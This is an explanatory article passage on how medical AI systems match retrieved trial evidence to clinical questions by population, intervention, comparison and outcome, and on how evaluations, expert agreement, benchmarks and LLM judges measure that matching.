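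A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* also suggests that a good collection of sources isn't enough. According to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*, the study found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" flaws in their methods. The products also differ in their underlying models, so we can't tell from the comparison whether search or the use of evidence made the difference.

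For the running question, the limit is clearly how well the model uses the evidence. Nobody seems to have run a direct trial, so even a perfect search can't retrieve one, but a better model can make the indirect comparison and explain its weakness.

### When to state the mismatch and when to abstain

A system can't abstain every time a study doesn't match the question, so it needs to decide which differences to mention and which are serious enough that it should withhold a conclusion.

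Models are poor at making this decision from a general impression. When Wang and Chen tested models without supplying any text, the questions included 1,054 on which Cochrane reviews had found no adequate evidence. GPT-5 recognised 37% of these, and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 622 of the 1,054, including a question about whether drugs relieve anxiety in patients with chronic lung disease. On questions from narrative guidelines it made the opposite error, and only 5% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. Telling such a model to be more cautious would reduce its unsupported "yes" answers but increase its incorrect "no evidence" answers.

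Comparing PICO elements gives the decision a firmer basis. The system can check whether any plausible effect of a mismatch would change the doctor's choice, which is similar to the earlier test for missing items in a risk score.

| Likely effect of the mismatch | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Answer, and mention the difference briefly | The participants were a few years older than the patient |
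| A different size of benefit, but probably the same choice | Answer, with the mismatch stated first and the certainty lowered | CREDENCE and CARMELINA for the running question |
| The studies answer only part of the question | Answer that part and name the part without evidence | Trials of both drug classes that measured only HbA1c |
| Possibly the opposite choice | Give no recommendation, and describe the missing evidence | Trials of heart rhythm drugs that counted only extra heartbeats |

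The running question belongs in the second row, though not by a wide margin. The interval for linagliptin in CARMELINA started at 0.89. If that was its true effect, the hazard ratio for canagliflozin against linagliptin would be 0.80 / 0.89 = 0.90, which still favours canagliflozin. The order reverses only if canagliflozin's effect was also near the weak end of its interval, since 0.95 / 0.89 = 1.07. Both are unlikely to be true at once. A better answer than the constructed one would be:

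> Probably, but no large trial appears to have tested this directly. In patients with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, canagliflozin reduced cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke by 20% compared with placebo (CREDENCE). Linagliptin did no better than placebo (CARMELINA). Together, these trials suggest that the rate of these events is about 22% lower with the SGLT2 inhibitor (plausible range 2% to 37%). The trials enrolled somewhat different patients, so certainty is moderate at best.

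The mismatch comes in the first sentence because a busy doctor may not read to the end. The word "placebo" appears with each result, which prevents the error in the third step of the sequence. A general warning such as "consult the original sources" would be much less useful because it could be added to any answer and doesn't identify the missing comparison.

The stakes matter too. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, both measured against giving no answer. Answering is worthwhile if

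*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, *p* must exceed 75%. GPT-5's accuracy of 75.2% with similar abstracts is barely above that. Stating the mismatch lowers *h*, because a doctor who knows the comparison is indirect can look for more evidence or choose on other grounds. Patients are less able to do this, so a system for patients should require a higher *p* before it recommends a treatment.

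When a system abstains, it should identify the missing element. In 1988, a useful reply about the heart rhythm drugs would have been that they suppressed extra heartbeats, but nobody had yet shown whether they prevented deaths, so a doctor should look for a trial that counted deaths before prescribing them.

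## Measuring how well evidence matches the question

To find out whether a system matches studies to questions, a developer has to run it on many questions and score the results. Most published evaluations score either the extraction of PICO elements, which comes before matching, or the final answer, which comes after it, but not the match itself. A system can do well on both while citing studies that don't fit the question.

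### Extraction, matching and answers

The table separates the three measurements, using the running question and CREDENCE, the trial of canagliflozin against placebo.

| Measurement | What the evaluator checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Whether the system identified the study's elements correctly | It recorded CREDENCE's comparison as placebo |
| Matching | Whether those elements fit the question's | Placebo does not fit a question about DPP-4 inhibitors |
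| Answer | Whether the conclusion is right | SGLT2 inhibitors do, or do not, reduce cardiovascular events more |

A system can label every element of CREDENCE correctly, earning a perfect F1 for extraction, and still present the trial as a comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors. It can also reach the right conclusion from studies that don't match the question, either because the model learned the answer in training or because those studies happen to support it. The constructed answer in the previous section was probably right for one of these reasons.

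A developer who knows only the share of correct answers can't tell which step to fix. A system that gets an answer right by luck is also likely to get it wrong when a user asks about a different comparison or outcome.

### Ten studies scored in two ways

Suppose a search for the running question returns ten imaginary studies, and an evaluator compares each one with the question:

| Studies | P | I | C | O | What they tested |
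|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The two drug classes, on cardiovascular events |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The two drug classes, on blood sugar |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | An SGLT2 inhibitor against placebo, on cardiovascular events |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | An SGLT2 inhibitor against placebo, on blood sugar |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | An older drug against a DPP-4 inhibitor, on blood sugar |
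| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | An SGLT2 inhibitor against placebo, on blood sugar, in patients with healthy kidneys |

Eight studies match on the population, nine on the intervention, five on the comparison and four on the outcome. The average match per element is

(8 + 9 + 5 + 4) / 40 = 65%

but only two of the ten studies match on all four elements, so the full-match rate is 20%. A developer who reports the 65% gives the impression that about two-thirds of the evidence fits the question, when four-fifths of the studies have at least one mismatch.

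The four separate counts are consistent with anywhere from zero to four full matches, depending on whether the mismatches fall in the same studies or different ones, so the evaluator has to count full matches directly. The separate counts are still worth reporting because they show where the search is weak, which here is in comparisons and outcomes.

The full-match rate can also mislead. If the database holds only two studies that match completely, a list of ten can score at most 20%, even with perfect recall. For the real running question, every system would score 0%, because no direct trial seems to exist. A search that found both CREDENCE and CARMELINA, the two trials needed for the indirect comparison, would score the same as one that returned ten studies of blood sugar. For such questions, the evaluator has to decide in advance which partly matching studies would support an answer and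 check whether the search found them.

Evaluators also need a separate category for elements that an abstract doesn't report. Without it, two evaluators could report different rates for the same search.

### Experts comparing trials with claims on Reddit

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured matching element by element in *Decide less, communicate more*. They asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against randomized controlled trials, to see how well people could do this as an upper limit for automatic fact-checking.

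The claims came from an existing collection of 22,000 posts about 24 health conditions. A language model extracted the population, intervention and outcome of each claim. The researchers left out the comparison because people rarely state one in claims such as "Vitamin C cured my flu". An embedding search then retrieved ten abstracts per claim from the Trialstreamer database of trial reports.

The experts rated each abstract as relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant, both overall and on its population, intervention and outcome. "Somewhat relevant" meant that an element was related to the claim but too different to verify it directly, even if everything else matched. For example, a trial in patients with ordinary acid reflux was somewhat relevant to a claim about reflux that reaches the throat. If an abstract was relevant overall, the expert also judged whether it supported the claim. After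 reading all ten abstracts, the expert gave a final judgement, which could be "No Relevant Abstracts", and wrote a short explanation.

Each expert assessed 20 claims over three rounds, which produced 1,000 ratings of abstracts and 100 final judgements. The researchers revised the instructions between rounds. The table shows how well the experts agreed in the last round, which covered five claims. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

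| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Population | 0.416 |
| Intervention | 0.714 |
| Outcome | 0.200 |
| Overall relevance of the abstract | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supports the claim | 0.170 |
| Final judgement from the abstracts | 0.124 |
| Final judgement from the expert's own knowledge | −0.184 |

The researchers considered about 0.5 a reasonable target, and only the intervention reached it. This is plausible because experts can usually recognise an intervention by its name, but they have to judge whether an outcome is close enough. For example, in response to the claim that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems, an expert asked how quickly it was supposed to work, and another comment was that less inflammation alone should not count as success.

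Of the 25 final judgements in the last round, 20 were "No Relevant Abstracts". All five experts chose this judgement for three of the five claims. A medical expert checked the elements extracted from 55 claims and found each element over 90% accurate, so extraction was not the main problem. The system mostly identified what the claims were about but did not retrieve trials that could verify them.

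Often, there may have been no trial that matched the claim. In one post, someone with epilepsy asks whether grapefruit changes how the drugs oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam work. The population (people with epilepsy), intervention (eating grapefruit while taking these drugs) and outcome (the drugs' effectiveness) are all clear. But according to Joseph and colleagues, no randomized trial has tested this, and one may not be feasible. Other claims had no intervention, concerned something too harmful to test on people, or were of too little medical interest for anyone to run a trial. Before the last round, the researchers used a language model to remove claims that a trial could not test, but most of the remaining claims still could not be verified.

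A low match rate can mean either that the search missed matching studies or that none exist. This experiment can't distinguish these cases because the experts did not search for trials themselves. To do so, an evaluator needs some questions known to have a matching study.

The same paper offers some evidence that averaging the scores for individual elements makes a search look better than it is. While choosing a search method, the researchers compared eight settings on five claims, and a medical expert scored the abstracts from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (relevant). The highest-scoring setting averaged 2.4 for population, 1.7 for intervention and 2.2 for outcome, but only 1.7 for overall relevance. In all eight settings, the overall score was no higher than the lowest of the three element scores, as we would expect if one bad mismatch is enough to make a trial useless.

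### Why kappa can be low when experts mostly agree

Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*_o with the agreement *p*_e that would occur by chance if each expert kept using the labels equally often but applied them at random:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Suppose two experts each label 100 abstracts as relevant or irrelevant and disagree on eight, with each expert calling four of those eight relevant. The kappa depends heavily on how common relevant abstracts are:

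| Abstracts | Both say relevant | Both say irrelevant | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few are relevant | 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Half are relevant | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

In the first row, each expert calls only five abstracts relevant. Two people who each picked five at random would agree on about 90% of all the abstracts, because both would call nearly all of them irrelevant. The experts agree on 92%, which is barely more than chance would produce.

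Something similar happened with the five Reddit claims. Five experts judged each claim, which gives ten pairs of final judgements per claim and 50 in total. The experts unanimously chose "No Relevant Abstracts" for three claims, so all 30 of those pairs agree. Five of the other ten judgements had the same label, which adds at least four agreeing pairs. At least 34 of the 50 pairs, or 68%, therefore agreed. But because 80% of all judgements had this label, chance alone would produce at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% agreement. A kappa of 0.124 is therefore compatible with experts who agreed most of the time.

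The low kappa is still meaningful. In the first row of the table, the two experts between them called nine abstracts relevant but agreed on only one of those. Their agreement on the 91 irrelevant abstracts is of little use to a doctor, who needs to know whether the few promising ones apply. It is best to report the raw agreement, the kappa and the number of items with each label, and to include enough questions with known matching studies that "irrelevant" isn't nearly always the right label.

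Low agreement among experts also limits how closely an evaluator can expect software to match their ratings. If experts often disagree about whether an outcome matches, a program that copies one expert perfectly will often give different ratings from the others. A developer who has ratings from only one expert will not notice these differences.

### The case for dialogue instead of verdicts

Joseph and colleagues conclude that a system should discuss a claim with the person, as a doctor would, rather than simply return a verdict. It should ask what the person means, correct mistaken assumptions, and steer them towards a related claim that studies can address. If there is no such claim, it should abstain.

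In one example, a person with ADHD writes that their medication seems to stop working in the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. The post mentions herbs that are "proven" to regulate the cycle. A fact-checker could look for trials of herbs and menstruation and return a verdict, but the person wants the ADHD medication to work. The experts considered the premise that the cycle affects the medication to be wrong, and they disagreed about whether to judge that premise as well as the claim about herbs. Asking the user a question might settle that disagreement, but better search would not.

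An explanation can be a better output than a verdict label. If pineapple juice helps with sinus problems only slowly and weakly, one expert may call the claim slightly inaccurate and another dangerously misleading. In discussion, the experts often accepted each other's explanations even though they had chosen different labels.

The evidence for having the system ask questions is stronger than the evidence for having it no longer give verdicts. The researchers did not build or test the conversational system, and they acknowledge that it might be slow and hard to scale. The claims came from informal posts, so a doctor's question that states all four elements would probably remove some of the disagreement. Clarifying the grapefruit question also wouldn't change the fact that no trial has tested it, which the system would still have to report.

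Adding the comparison could have reduced one of the disagreements from an earlier round. The claim was that prednisone, a steroid, reduces kidney inflammation in lupus. After reading the same abstracts, one expert concluded that they supported the claim, another that they partially refuted it, and a third that none was relevant. The third pointed out that patients in every group had received prednisone, so no trial compared taking it with not taking it. Joseph and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about which of several elements to prioritise, and they gave clearer instructions in the last round. But the third expert's objection was about the comparison, the only PICO element that the experts were not asked to rate.

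Developers can use verdicts on how well evidence matches a question for testing, even if they don't show them to users. Experts should find it easier to agree on whether a trial used a placebo comparison than on whether a health claim is true, because the first question is narrower.

### Right studies, wrong answers

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) used the MedEvidence benchmark to test whether language models reach the same conclusions as published Cochrane reviews. They gave the models the studies behind each review, so the models didn't have to search for them. The benchmark has 284 questions from 100 reviews, based on 329 articles. For each question, a model can answer that an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are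 insufficient.

The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. The best clinician stayed below 75%, but had far less time than the original reviewers. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when the effect was uncertain. They tended to commit to a plausible conclusion, even when prompted to consider the study design, the population and the strength of the evidence. Further training on medical text did not help and usually lowered accuracy.

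These models are old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The test still shows that a system can have the right studies and reach the wrong conclusion. It does not measure retrieval, because the models did not have to find the studies.

The "insufficient data" questions come closest to testing PICO matching. They come with studies chosen because they compared the right treatments but did not report the outcome, or measured the right outcome against a different control. Imaginary trial C, which compared the two drug classes on blood sugar, has the first mismatch, and CREDENCE has the second. A model that answers "lower" has treated a partial match as a full one. On average, the models did somewhat worse on these questions than on those with a clear "higher" or "lower" answer.

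The fixed options don't allow for qualified answers, though. If the running question were in the benchmark with CREDENCE and CARMELINA as its sources, the expected answer would probably be "insufficient data". A model would get no credit for making the indirect comparison, even if its answer included the comparison's weakness. A fairer test would accept either answer to such questions, as long as it came with a statement that no trial had compared the two drugs directly.

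Polzak and colleagues also found that models did better when the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all the studies agreed and 41.2% when none did. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies agreed. If the model interprets each study as the reviewers did, it will probably also interpret them correctly together. The result therefore doesn't fully distinguish evidence that conflicts from evidence that is hard for this model to interpret.

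### Comparing chatbots and clinical tools

Blasingame and colleagues, whose study supplied the running question, put all 45 PICO questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok-3 in early 2025. An information scientist searched PubMed and wrote an evidence summary for each question. Pairs of information scientists then compared the main points of each summary with those of each chatbot's answer.

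Of the 225 answers, 47 (20.9%) were in total alignment with the summary, 177 (78.7%) in partial alignment and 1 (0.4%) in none. The low figure for total alignment overstates the disagreement, because in 151 of the partially aligned answers, the answer and the summary agreed on every point they both covered and differed only in what one or both added. The evaluators therefore found no disagreement in 198 of the 225 answers (88%). Additions were to be expected, since the summaries averaged 1,668 words and the chatbots' answers between 286 and 497.

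Agreement with a summary doesn't establish that an answer is accurate or that its evidence matches the question. Blasingame and colleagues chose not to treat their summaries as a reference standard because no clinical expert had checked them. A chatbot and an information scientist could agree that SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart while citing different trials, or both could cite the same placebo trials and overlook the missing comparison. One rater in each pair had also written the summary and knew which answer came from a chatbot, which could have influenced the ratings.

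*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, tested eight tools that retrieve documents, including OpenEvidence, Consensus and Elicit, on twelve questions. The team had ChatGPT list the medical concepts in all the answers, then divided the concepts into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". This shows what one tool omits and another includes. But if all eight omitted the fact that a trial had used placebo, the list would omit it too.

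Low, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Answering real-world clinical questions*, came closer to measuring the match. They put 50 questions to OpenEvidence, three general models from early 2024 (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and ChatRWD. ChatRWD runs a new observational study for each question instead of searching the literature. It turns the question into PICO elements, shows them to the user for correction, and selects suitable patients for the study from the health records of 159 million people.

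Nine physicians judged whether each answer addressed the question and whether good evidence supported it. An appropriate PICO was one of their criteria for good evidence. By majority vote, 58% of ChatRWD's answers and 24% of OpenEvidence's were both relevant and evidence-based, compared with 2 to 10% for the general models. The general models' scores are out of date because many of their citations did not exist, a problem that current models with web search have largely overcome.

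The physicians also judged whether each answer was good enough to justify or change what a doctor does, which Low and colleagues call actionable. The result depended on whether published studies already addressed the question:

| Questions | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence exists (27) | 48% | 37% |
| No published evidence (23) | 9% | 52% |
| All 50 | 30% | 44% |

ChatRWD's lead depends on the researchers' deliberate choice to include many questions without published evidence. If only 10% of the questions lacked published evidence, the same success rates on each kind of question would give OpenEvidence 44% and ChatRWD 39%. The two would tie if about 20% of the questions lacked it, though that figure is very uncertain because each group had so few questions. A matching score therefore depends heavily on how many questions have a study to match.

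The choice of questions also helped ChatRWD in other ways. Every question had to suit a study of patient records, have four definable PICO elements and compare two active treatments. The questions came from, or were inspired by, requests that physicians had sent to Atropos Health, the company behind ChatRWD. The paper lists Atropos Health among its authors' affiliations. None of the nine physicians worked for the company, but they could tell which system had written each answer.

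Some of the failures concern a single PICO element. ChatRWD included antibiotics in a question about migraine drugs, an error in the intervention. In a question about leg surgery, it included operations on the arms. General models sometimes used studies of ulcerative colitis for a question about Crohn's disease, a mismatch in the population. Two specialists in medical data graded ChatRWD's definition of each PICO element as good, acceptable or incorrect. Evaluators could grade retrieved studies the same way. Unlike an overall judgement of "not relevant", this would show which element was wrong.

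The *Nature Medicine* comparison mentioned earlier, in which general models outperformed two clinical tools, tested each system as a whole, so it doesn't show which product's search matches evidence best. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that ChatGPT-5 and two medical tools that use retrieval suggested the right diagnosis or a plausible one at similar rates. It suggests this may be because evidence on rare diseases is scarce or doesn't fit the way the question is phrased. Testing that explanation would require examining the retrieved documents.

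### What evaluators usually leave out

Few evaluations of medical RAG examine the retrieved documents at all. In a review published in August 2026, Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined 157 studies of such systems in health care:

| What the studies reported | Number of studies | Share |
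|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluation of retrieval | 47 of 157 | 29.9% |
| Whether answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 | 26.1% |
| A detailed check of claims against evidence | 22 of 157 | 14.0% |
| Ratings by people | 94 of 157 | 59.9% |
| Agreement between those people | 26 of 94 | 27.7% |
| Ratings by a language model | 41 of 157 | 26.1% |
| Measures against bias in that model | 15 of 41 | 36.6% |

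About 70% of the studies therefore give developers no separate measure of the search. The other 30% may not have measured PICO matching either, because a document can count as relevant if it is on the right topic or contains a needed fact, as in the retrieval measures of Kim and colleagues. Nearly three-quarters of the studies with human ratings did not report how well the raters agreed, and given the results from the Reddit claims, readers can't assume agreement was good.

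In 140 of the 157 studies, researchers tested the system only offline, not in clinical work. Offline test questions are often complete and well formed. A system that matches studies well when a question states all four PICO elements may do much worse when a doctor leaves out the comparison.

### Language models as judges

Experts are expensive, and those who checked the Reddit claims needed about 20 minutes for each claim, so checking thousands of answers by hand is rarely practical. Many developers therefore have a language model rate the answers, a method usually called LLM-as-judge.

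FactPICO, a 2024 benchmark of 345 plain-language summaries of randomized trials, was an early attempt to organise such ratings by PICO. Experts checked whether each summary correctly described the trial's population, intervention, comparison, outcome and findings. Automatic scores, including some based on language models, agreed poorly with the experts on individual summaries. The language models of that time are now obsolete, but the benchmark also compared each summary with its own trial rather than with a reader's question. An accurate summary of CREDENCE would therefore pass no matter what the reader had asked.

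*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes MedGuard, a newer judge model that also checks whether evidence applies. It reads a medical answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. It is designed to work in three steps: acquire the relevant information and sources, appraise their credibility and applicability, and apply them to the case.

In one example, an answer recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. It cites a real US guideline that excludes people with levels above 190. The exclusion doesn't mean a statin is inappropriate for this patient, so the recommendation may well be right, but the guideline doesn't support it. An evaluator who scored only the final recommendation, or checked only that the guideline exists, would miss this error.

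MedGuard's two labels, safe and unsafe, are too coarse for grading directness. An answer is safe only if it meets the criteria and there is enough information to support that judgement. Every other answer is unsafe. This rule makes sense for blocking dangerous advice, but to measure matching, a judge also needs a category for indirect evidence that is still usable. Without one, the judge has to treat a comparison openly presented as indirect as either fully supported or an error.

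A judge can also be biased towards its own answers, as may have happened in the test of PICOs-RAG. A developer can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different model family, asking it about one element at a time, and comparing a sample of its ratings with those of several experts. A judge is less likely to reward fluent writing when asked "Was the comparison a DPP-4 inhibitor?" than when asked "Is this answer well supported?"

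### Changing one element at a time

A developer can also test matching by changing one PICO element of the question and checking whether the evidence and the answer change as they should. An earlier test altered the CREDENCE abstract to check whether a model reads the comparison. Changing the question also tests the search.

The developer has to write down the expected result for each version in advance, because not every change should lead to a different conclusion:

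| Version of the running question | Expected evidence | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | CREDENCE and CARMELINA, as an indirect comparison | Probably yes |
| Placebo instead of DPP-4 inhibitors | CREDENCE, now as direct evidence | Yes, with higher certainty |
| HbA1c instead of cardiovascular events | Trials comparing the two classes on HbA1c | Uncertain, because few participants had impaired kidneys |
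| Normal kidneys instead of moderate impairment | More weight on trials such as CANVAS | Probably much the same |
| Same elements, different wording | No change | No change |

The last row is a control. Search results vary a little with wording, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. One way to measure the change in results is to divide the number of studies that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

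overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists of ten share eight studies, they contain twelve different studies, so the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. If the overlap is 67% both when the comparison changes and when only the wording does, there is no sign that the search uses the comparison. If the overlap falls to 25% when the comparison changes but stays at 67% when only the wording does, the search is responding to the comparison.

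CREDENCE belongs in the results for both the original and the placebo version, but its role should change from indirect to direct evidence. Overlap alone doesn't measure that change, so the developer also has to check how the system labels the match and whether the answer states it.

The fairest way to score the answers is to count a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random gets about half the questions and a quarter of the pairs right. Scoring by pairs can therefore reveal that a model ignores the PICO element that differs between the two questions, which accuracy on individual questions can hide.

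No published evaluation appears to change one PICO element of a clinical question and then check both the retrieved studies and the answer. The closest is a part of MedGuard's benchmark that uses pairs of cases with the same patient consultation but different proposed drugs. In each pair, one drug interacts with something the patient already takes or conflicts with a condition the patient has, and the other doesn't. There are 1,380 pairs about interactions and 1,063 about conflicting conditions. The table gives F1 in percent for three models.

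| Model | Average of all 11 tests | Drug interactions | Conflicting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuard, 27 billion parameters | 87.4 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3 | 47.8 | 58.3 |

Random guessing would score about 50% on these pairs. These recent models do well on average, but they are not far above chance when two cases differ only in the drug. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below chance on the interaction pairs.

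The labels may explain part of this. They cover only the specified interaction or condition, so a model that noticed some other problem with the "safe" drug could be marked down for a reasonable objection. The benchmark also tests whether a drug suits a patient rather than whether a study suits a question, and it involves no search. But both tasks require noticing that one changed element reverses the answer while the rest of the text stays the same. A similar set of pairs for clinical questions would take little work to build from questions with known evidence, because each question can supply several versions.
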